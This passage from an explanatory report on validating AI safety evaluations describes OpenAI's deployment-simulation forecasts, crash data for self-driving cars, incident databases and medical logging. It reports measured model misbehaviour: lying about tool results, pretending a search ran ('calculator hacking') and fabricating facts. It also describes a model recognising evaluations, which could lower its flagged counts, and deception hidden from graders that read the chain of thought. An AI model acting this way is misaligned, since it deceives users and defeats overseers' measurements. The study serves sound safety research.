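negative log-likelihood per reply = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and lower is better for both scores. Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the rate they actually believe. Under an improper rule, they could improve their expected score by reporting a higher or lower rate.

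The two rules can still disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies turn out to be bad:

| Forecast | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 0.009900 | 0.0560 |
| 2% (twice too high) | 0.010000 | 0.0591 |
| 0.1% (ten times too low) | 0.009981 | 0.0701 |

Suppose a harm occurs in 1% of cases, and one forecast was 0.1% and another was 2%. The Brier score is slightly better for the 0.1% forecast because it depends on the absolute gap, which is 0.9 percentage points for that forecast and 1 point for the other. The negative log-likelihood is clearly better for the 2% forecast. For rare harms, this second ranking is usually the better one, because a company that expected one incident and got ten is in more trouble than one that expected twenty and got ten.

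Under the negative log-likelihood, a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinitely bad score if a single case occurs. A common remedy is Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from K cases in N test replies as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). Zero cases in 100,000 replies then become a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000.

### How OpenAI simulated a release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* applies this procedure to ChatGPT. The researchers took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Graders (copies of GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions) then checked each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on a list. The share of replies they flagged was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the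 same graders on real traffic and compared the rates with the forecast.

Because the conversations are a random sample of real ones, harmful requests appear in them about as often as in real use, so the share of bad replies needs no adjustment for how common each request is. The conversations also look less like a test to the new model. When asked to tell evaluations from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests.

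The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 200,000 from each of the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

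For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine concerned deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool or claiming to work in the background. The window for the outcome ran from day 7 to day 21 after release. The team preregistered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate stayed the same as for the previous model.
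- They would be more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's older test, called Challenging Prompts.
- No new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, so its failure rates are far above those in ordinary use. To turn its scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' scores to their observed rates, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. These forecasts were fragile because each line was fitted to only three points. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 11.4. Challenging Prompts also covers only nine of the 20 categories.

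The limit of 3 per 100,000 in the last hypothesis follows from the sample size. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour with at least ten cases among 700,000 replies. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would produce 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The assumption about the audit is the weak point.

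### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are always common and others always rare, and any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. Using only the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

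The simulation did better than the older test at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the categories that both cover, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. Nine of the 13 large changes come from earlier releases, for which the researchers made their predictions after the fact.

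For the rates themselves, the result depends on the rival. The simulation had the better score in six of nine categories against the older test (p = 0.047). Against the assumption that nothing would change, it won in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score (p = 0.66), so the study's main hypothesis failed. Some of the individual forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the record was:

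| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was successful. The rate tripled, and anyone relying on the previous model's record would have missed the increase. The researchers stress that the simulation does best where rates change. It beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This comparison favors the simulation, because the no-change assumption is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Also, nobody knows on release day which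 categories will be in that group.

The failed hypothesis also shows that the average negative log-likelihood depends mostly on the common categories. The loss on fabricated facts was about 700 times the loss on self-harm, where the simulation also did slightly worse than the no-change assumption. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. A developer who cares more about self-harm than about fabricated facts should assign weights to the categories in advance, since choosing them later would defeat the purpose of registration.

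The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. In 700,000 replies, that means about 246 cases when the forecast was about 12. The behaviour is fairly harmless, but an error of the same size for help with violent crime would have been serious. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

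The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new type of misaligned behaviour, as the researchers had predicted. To test the audit, they ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and found that it would have revealed the problem before launch. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

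### Where the errors came from

A simulated release can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed conversations from after the release, using GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then a product:

observed rate ÷ forecast = (observed rate ÷ rate in the replay of new conversations) × (rate in the replay of new conversations ÷ forecast)

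The first ratio isolates the effect of the test environment because the model and the conversations are the same on both sides. The second ratio isolates the change in use because it compares new conversations with old ones in the same test environment. The two errors can partly cancel each other.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this.

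This result is more encouraging than the opposite would have been, because engineers can fix a test environment but can't prevent changes in how users behave. A developer can also look for the problem before release by rerunning the old model on its own past conversations and comparing the rates with those from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next release, includes such a comparison for GPT-5.4. It calls the method "still experimental" and says the estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

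Changes in use still matter. In the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions, but either way a forecast needs dates. The researchers had sampled old conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been a better guide.

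Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to pick the real transcript from a pair. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When the simulator lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time.

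OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The judge picked Astra's simulated transcript as the real one 42.6% of the time. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, 34 flags is too low an estimate for real use. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same monitor on Astra's real work and publish the count.

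### What blinding meant in this study

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on OSF on March 6, 2026. They write that this was before the release, but their outcome window implies a March 5 release, and the model's safety document has the same date. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts with the same categories, time window, hypotheses and scoring rule. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the new forecasts were blind to them, although the model had been in public use for more than six weeks.

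Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered figures for the rival forecasts and corrected them. The paper reports the results at each stage:

| Forecasts | Better than the previous rate | p | Better than the older test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6 | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| Registered April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
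| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

One mistake was a typing error. The registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Rescoring that category with the right number accounts for the entire change between April and the final analysis in the comparison with the previous rate. The other mistake was in the code for the older test's forecasts, and correcting it reduced the simulation's advantage. Because the team changed the inputs after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

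Blinding kept the researchers from adjusting their forecasts to fit the outcome. As OpenAI employees, though, they might still have heard other things about GPT-5.4 in those six weeks. The conversations were also on the company's own servers, so outsiders cannot verify that nobody looked at them early. An independent custodian could hold the outcome data until the forecasts are final.

The April forecasts also came too late to inform the release. The March forecasts came early enough but did not clearly beat either rival. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included some estimates at release, such as that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected fewer in practice because other safety filters would catch some. The study later observed 63.4. If the two documents counted violations in the same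 way, the published estimate was too low, and the improved simulation, at 36.5, was further off. Publishing such estimates is still a good habit, because readers can hold the company to a number like 46.6 but not to a statement that the model performs on par with its predecessor.

### One grader for both the forecast and the outcome

Using the same graders before and after release is the right way to compare the two rates, because a change of grader could look like a change in the model. But this comparison can't reveal a mistake common to both measurements. If 60 in every 100,000 replies are harassing and the graders miss half of them, both in the simulation and in real traffic, the forecast and the observed rate will both be 30 per 100,000. The forecast will look perfect even though it is half the true rate.

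Graders could realistically make the same mistake in a simulated release and in real traffic, in which case the two rates would agree and nobody would have a reason to investigate. When GPT-5.5 scored badly for hate on Challenging Prompts, for example, OpenAI investigated and found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. According to the same document, removing personal details from conversations may also lead graders to see fabricated facts where there are none, possibly more often for one model than for another.

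Forecasts of deception are also harder to check because the graders often recognise deception from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a future model reasons less openly, the graders will flag fewer cases both before and after release, and the forecasts could look accurate while deception increases.

OpenAI reused graders that it had already validated for earlier safety documents. A separate human check of both sets of replies would be more convincing, but a purely random sample would be inefficient. At 35 cases per 100,000, people would have to read 10,000 replies to find three or four. A better method is to have them read many of the flagged replies and a large random sample of the rest, which gives estimates of both false alarms and misses. Outcomes that do not depend on a grader, such as incident reports, offer another check.

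The study validates a narrower claim than its title suggests. It shows how well replayed conversations predict what OpenAI's graders will flag in ordinary ChatGPT use, but not how much harm the flagged replies cause. It also provides little evidence about very rare behaviour, since OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### What outside evaluators can do with public conversations

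The method relies on private conversations that only the developer has. To test whether outsiders could use public data instead, the researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Users agreed to share these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

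*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts correlated at 0.65 with the observed rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. That is a wide margin, but the observed rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the public data can still separate rare failures from common ones. The public data also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although no model in the original conversations could have shown it.

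Forecasts based on the public data had errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools, so an evaluator forecasting a coding agent's behaviour needs a different collection of conversations.

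Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because it is hard to tell from an answer alone whether the model was uncertain.

Researchers can also use the same public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misaligned reply. The resulting ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that both tests covered. Sheahan and Carroll point out that two tests can agree because both measure general quality. This agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a match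 with real outcomes. The judge was also an OpenAI model scoring both OpenAI's and competitors' models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

A government institute or a university group could therefore make a rough forecast. It could replay WildChat with a new model on release day and register a rate for each category of ordinary chat, with an interval of at least a factor of three either way. It could not check the forecast, because the observed rates come from private traffic. OpenAI published such rates for GPT-5.4 without publishing anyone's conversations. If developers published these rates and their graders' instructions for every major release, outsiders could score their own forecasts and the developers' against the same outcomes.

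## Finding outcome data to compare with evaluation results

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 within weeks, because it had the traffic and had defined the outcome as whatever its graders flagged. Many decisions depend on claims that graders can't settle. A hospital needs to know whether patients do better, and a government may need to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Evaluators have to look elsewhere for data on these outcomes, and sometimes there won't be any.

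### Four sources of outcomes

Outcome data on AI comes mainly from four sources. The times in the table are rough.

| Source | What it measures | Who holds it | How soon it arrives | What it misses | Which tests it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What people asked and what the model did | Developers, hosting companies, makers of applications | Hours to weeks | Harm after the conversation ends | Tests of how often a model misbehaves |
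| Incident reports | Harms and near misses that someone noticed | Public databases, companies, regulators | Days to years | Unnoticed harm; exposure | Whether a test covers the failures that occur |
| Field studies | How people work with a system in its normal setting | Researchers and the organisation they study | Months | Other settings; what would have happened without the system | Tests of usefulness, or of errors that staff should catch |
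| Randomised trials | How much access to a model changes people's performance | Research teams | Months to years | Rare harms; newer models | Tests of abilities that could help a user |

Usage logs are the earliest data available, and deployment simulation depends on them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, describes the limits of these logs. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and it lists the obstacles practitioners described without measuring how common each one is. One obstacle is that logs seldom show what a user intended. A question about picking locks looks the same from a locksmith and a burglar. Another is the lack of verified answers. A log can show that a model cited a court case, but someone has to check whether the case exists, and such checks are often late or too expensive.

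Logs are also scattered. Parts of one product may run on several companies' servers, and privacy law or contracts may stop those companies from sharing their logs. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no logs of that use.

Incident reports cover harm that logs miss. The best-known public collections, such as the AI Incident Database, rely on volunteers to submit cases, which editors then filter. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that these databases lack support from industry and government and often omit the details needed to learn from a case. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it, but there is no agreed definition, and each database applies its own criteria. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent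 on news coverage." Companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. Some harms are never recorded as incidents because they affect thousands of people slightly and nobody notices.

A single well-documented incident can refute a strong claim, such as a developer's claim that its filters block every request of a certain kind. Incident counts can confirm a claim about a rate, such as "fewer than one conversation in a million", only if someone also knows how many conversations took place.

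Field studies can show whether people catch a model's mistakes, which is hard to learn from logs or incident reports. But field studies are slow to start. A participant in the NIST workshops described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from full ethical review. By the time a study is approved, the developer may have replaced the model.

Whatever the source, the outcome has to match the claim the test supported. The council that bought a chatbot for its tenants had tested whether the replies were accurate. Complaints would suit a claim about satisfaction, but they would be a poor outcome for a claim about accuracy, because a tenant who gets wrong advice about a deposit may never find out.

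### Crashes, miles and self-driving cars

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* examines how people use data that companies collect to satisfy a regulator to compare systems. Its main case is self-driving cars, because people have counted their outcomes for more than a decade.

Since 2014 California has required companies to report "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes over a test car because of a technology failure or another concern. In the year to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The reports include both the number of disengagements and the miles driven, so anyone can calculate a rate, but the department says it did not design them for comparisons. Disengagements are a poor measure of safety because companies choose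 their own routes and cautious safety drivers take over more often than relaxed ones. A company could lower its rate by moving to quieter streets.

Federal data has the opposite problem. Crashes are much closer to what people mean by safety, and companies have had to report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration since 2021, but they don't have to report the miles their cars drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, analysed the reports for 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 89 such crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox.

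Waymo has the most crashes of the three companies, but it is the only one that publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Zoox's 10 crashes would be 10 per million miles if its cars had driven 1 million miles, and 0.5 per million if they had driven 20 million. Waymo had 64 of its crashes in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. IIHS calculated that this was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places.

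The crash reports also need a lot of cleaning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct, relevant crashes. Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a car without a driver, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise enters "Remote". A search for "None" in the 2021–2024 reports would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

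A tow can also be a misleading sign of a serious crash. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party did. Jang attributes this to companies towing any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. If any tow counts as serious, crashes while reversing appear ten times as common for self-driving cars as for human drivers, but counting only tows of the other vehicle leaves no reversing crashes in the data.

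### Waymo's first 7.14 million miles

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) combined the federal crash reports with Waymo's mileage data. All seven researchers worked for Waymo. Over 7.14 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 80% lower than the estimated 2.80 for human drivers. For police-reported crashes, the rate was 2.1, 55% lower than the human rate of 4.68.

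The injury figure is based on four crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 44% to 96%. The human rate is also an estimate, because people do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction is 71%. The researchers did not compare deaths or serious injuries, because Waymo had not driven enough miles.

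For minor crashes, the choice of comparison determined the answer. These are the figures for San Francisco, in crashes per million miles:

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo | Human | Waymo ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage | Reported to police, national | 16.5 | 4.10 | 4.0 |
| Any damage | Reported to police, local, with a correction for unreported crashes | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.57 |
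| Any damage, including parked cars | Contacts found by sensors and cameras in ride-hailing cars | 19.4 | 64.9 | 0.30 |
| Reported to police | Reported to police, local | 1.7 | 5.86 | 0.29 |

The top row is a mistake because it counts every crash for Waymo, however minor, but only the more serious crashes for people. Kusano and colleagues write that an earlier study by Cummings made this kind of comparison and concluded that Waymo crashed four times as often as human drivers. The third row probably errs in Waymo's favour, because the sensors in the human-driven ride-hailing cars also picked up events such as hitting a kerb without damage. Kusano and colleagues call the results for minor crashes inconclusive. The bottom row compares the same kinds of crash, but it is based on three Waymo crashes.

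Data from more miles have since given clearer results. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, about half the reduction implied by the three early crashes, although it used a different definition. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had data from 56.7 million miles, enough to divide the crashes into eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

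Researchers can learn something from crash data even without mileage. Jang compared the mix of crash types across all self-driving companies with the mix among human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of self-driving crashes than of human crashes, between 19% and 56% as large depending on the definitions. This can't show that self-driving cars have fewer of these crashes per mile, since the share would also fall if other types became more common. For Waymo, IIHS did find that the rate was 85% lower. The same method could work for chatbots whose developers publish no usage figures. An analyst could compare the mix of failures in the item-level data with the mix of reported incidents, as long as the press did not cover some types much more than others.

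IIHS staff reviewed the reports by hand, which their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the self-driving car had hit the other party. It tended to adopt the framing of the descriptions, which the companies had written, despite instructions to rely on the points of contact. Using AI to classify AI incidents is likely to lead to the same problem.

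Kusano and colleagues explain that developers can use simulation to predict a crash rate before launch, and that crash data can later help confirm the prediction. Their paper compares Waymo with human drivers, but not with any earlier forecast by Waymo. It is therefore good evidence about the cars, but it doesn't show how much to trust the simulations.

### The evaluation contract

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* restates these problems as an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that must hold before operational data can support a claim. Evaluators start with the claim and work out what data it needs, instead of starting with whatever data exists. The contract has five parts, which the last column applies to the council's chatbot.

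| Part | Problem in the driving data | What the council could write |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and outcome | Disengagements partly measure the safety driver's caution | Serious errors, as judged by two housing officers |
| Exposure | Federal reports contain no mileage | All replies to tenants from March to May, by topic |
| Domain | Waymo's results come from a few cities, without severe weather | Written questions from tenants, excluding evictions |
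| Capture | Waymo's sensors detect almost every contact, while people leave many crashes unreported | A random sample of logged replies, with a note of any gaps in the log |
| Governance | Only the operator has the mileage | The supplier hands over the logs, and an outside reviewer rechecks part of the sample |

Governance is the hardest part to get right because the organisation with the best data usually has the most to gain from a good result. Excluding it would often make the study impossible, so the contract instead calls for openness about data and methods, with independent replication where possible. The IIHS study was only partly independent. Its researchers had no stake in Waymo and decided for themselves which crashes to count, but they still relied on Waymo's mileage data and descriptions of its crashes.

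The contract is still only a concept, and its creators say it needs testing outside driving. Chatbots also lack a unit as natural as the mile. A conversation may contain one question or two hundred, and an agent may work for hours on one request. The council would get different error rates per reply, per conversation and per tenant, so it should choose the unit when it registers its forecast.

### Linking usage to incidents

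Exposure and harm are often in different hands. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments help to join three kinds of information:

- Integration data shows which products and industries use a model, and how much. The companies that host models usually hold it.
- Usage data shows what people do with each application. The application's developer usually holds it.
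- Incident and impact data shows what happened to people. It often comes from outside the industry, for instance from surveys or public reports.

OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and also makes the application. Duolingo Max is a language-learning product that Duolingo built on OpenAI's GPT-4, so neither company sees all the data.

Suppose reports of an AI medical assistant giving wrong drug doses double in a year. Integration data might show that three times as many clinics now use it, so the rate per clinic has fallen. Usage data might show that doctors who used to ask it for letters now ask about doses. The test before release may then have been accurate for the old use but not have covered the new one. Without all three kinds of data, an analyst could easily blame the model or the test for an increase caused by a change in use.

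Stein and colleagues list data that governments could request, with the drawbacks of each. Figures on use by industry may reveal business opportunities to competitors. People who agree to share their chats know that someone may read them, so their chats may not be typical. Counts of refused requests and closed accounts would show the scale of misuse, but having to publish them would give companies a reason to detect less of it. They suggest starting cheaply, with officials collecting incidents from public sources, and moving to compulsory reporting where voluntary requests fail.

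The proposal links outcomes to one another and to safeguards, but validating a test also requires linking outcomes to the evaluation record. The simplest way to do this is to include the same dated model version in the usage data, the incident report and the evaluation record. An incident report that names only "ChatGPT" could refer to any of dozens of versions.

### How MedLog joins an output to what followed

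Hospitals can make the link for each use of a model because they already record what happens to their patients. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a standard format for making this link. Each run of a model produces a record with nine fields: a header with the time and an identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal material such as reasoning traces, the output, the outcome, and feedback from users.

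The software opens the record when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes. Later messages use the identifier to add the output, then the treatment and its result once these are known. It is often uncertain whether an output influenced what followed, so the record can also include how strong the link is.

The researchers tried MedLog in four places. At a hospital in Bern, it logged 223,840 records from 212 patients for a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the model's average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Clinicians could have mistaken a drop in the score caused by out-of-date data for an improvement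 in the patient.

The model's developers had anticipated this weakness and tested for it before deployment, but found only a minor effect. Their test had left out the moments when key measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs. The outcomes revealed both the fault in the model and the gap in the test that had hidden it, so the next version of the test can include those moments.

In New York, MedLog recorded 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss them, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so an average across all records would not have revealed the error.

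The trial in San Diego was less informative about validity. A language model answered questions about patient records for a report on the quality of sepsis care, and its repeated answers agreed with one another 95.4% of the time, which measures reliability.

MedLog would be harder to use with a general chatbot, whose maker rarely learns what a user did with the advice. It could suit work whose results can be tracked. For example, a software company could record whether its engineers later had to undo a coding agent's change. Such records are sensitive, and MedLog lets a hospital store references to patient data instead of the data itself.

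### When the worst outcome may never be observed

Some of the most important evaluations concern catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. If no attack happens, there is no outcome to compare with the test result. A few years without an attack are weak evidence that a low-risk result was right, because perhaps nobody tried, or that a high-risk result was wrong, because the safeguards it prompted may have worked.

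Evaluators can look for intermediate outcomes, which are observable steps between a test score and the final harm. For misuse to succeed, someone has to want to cause harm, get past the model's safeguards, receive help that makes a difference and carry out the plan. A developer can count the misuse attempts it blocked, though the count depends on how well it detects them. Wei and Heim similarly include near misses in their definition of an incident. Researchers can study whether the help makes a difference by comparing how people perform with and without a model.

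*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind. Over eight weeks, novices attempted five tasks in a supervised laboratory, one group with AI models and the other with only the internet. The researchers registered the trial before it began and their analysis plan before they knew which group was which. They found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the whole series.

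*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested biology novices on written questions and computer tasks. Ten had no scientific background, and 47 had scientific training and programming experience. Access to AI made the novices much more accurate.

The contrast between the studies suggests that decision-makers should not use results from computer tasks to forecast practical success. Laboratory work is one step closer to the harm and requires skills that a written answer does not. Because the studies differed in their participants and tasks, the contrast does not prove that AI helps with computer tasks but not with laboratory work.

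Neither result establishes whether a model is safe to release. A trial can find no significant difference and still have missed a modest effect. The participants were volunteers under supervision, while a real attacker might have more time, prior training or skilled accomplices. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since built much more capable ones. No trial can show how many people will try to misuse a model or whether its safeguards will stop them.

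An evaluator could still use the model's benchmark scores to forecast such a trial's result, and register that forecast. The trial would then test whether the benchmark predicts what novices can do with that model's help. Estimating the probability of an attack from the trial's result would require assumptions about attackers that the trial cannot check.

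## Estimating predictive validity from few models and rare harms

Once an archive holds both test results and the outcomes that followed, an analyst can measure how well the tests predicted those outcomes. The calculation is simple, but few models have both a result and a matching outcome, many of those models are closely related, and the worst harms may not have occurred at all.

### What to pair with what

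The analyst first has to choose a unit of analysis. If the unit is the model, each model supplies one pair of numbers, such as its score on a safety test and its rate of harmful replies in use. This choice suits a government that wants to know whether models with better scores behave better, but the sample grows only as fast as developers release models.

If the unit is a type of behaviour, one model supplies many pairs. OpenAI got 60 pairs from three releases this way. Such pairs mostly show whether a test distinguishes common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, and are weaker evidence about whether it distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one.

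Single tasks give the most data. For example, a hospital that uses MedLog can pair every prediction with the patient's outcome. But even a million such records from one model can't show whether the test would rank the next model correctly.

### Correlation, calibration and errors

A correlation measures how closely test results and outcomes rise and fall together. That is enough for a buyer who only needs to know which of two products is better, but it doesn't measure whether the rates themselves are accurate. A test that understates every rate tenfold can still correlate perfectly with the outcome.

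Someone who has to decide whether a rate is below a limit needs a calibration curve, which compares forecast rates with observed ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports enough data for a crude curve. For GPT-5.4, the nine kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's older test also covers can be sorted by forecast rate into three groups of three. In the lowest group, the forecasts averaged 4.9 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rates averaged 6.9. The corresponding averages were 13.1 and 13.7 in the middle group, and 51.2 and 70.9 in the highest. The forecasts were about right in the middle group and nearly 30% too low in the other two, but three categories per group are too few to justify a standing correction.

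The most useful summary for deciding whether to release or restrict a model is a table of false alarms (warnings not followed by harm) and false clearances (harms that occurred without a warning). The table below covers the same nine categories and three releases. A rise in a category's rate counts as harm, and a prediction of no change from the older test counts as no warning.

| What happened | Deployment simulation | Older test |
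|---|---|---|
| Rate rose after a warning | 9 | 9 |
| Rate rose without a warning (false clearance) | 5 | 5 |
| Rate fell after a warning (false alarm) | 2 | 5 |
| Rate fell without a warning | 11 | 8 |

The simulation predicted the direction of more changes correctly overall, but only because it raised fewer false alarms. A developer who wants to avoid unnecessary delays would prefer it. A regulator who mainly fears missed dangers would have to look at the larger changes, of at least a factor of 1.5, where the simulation predicted seven of the eight rises and the older test predicted five.

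The threshold for a warning should depend on how bad a false clearance is compared with a false alarm. If a false clearance is 19 times as bad, the decision-maker should act whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. This rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

### What ten models can show

Suppose ten models have both a test result and an outcome, and the correlation is 0.6. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

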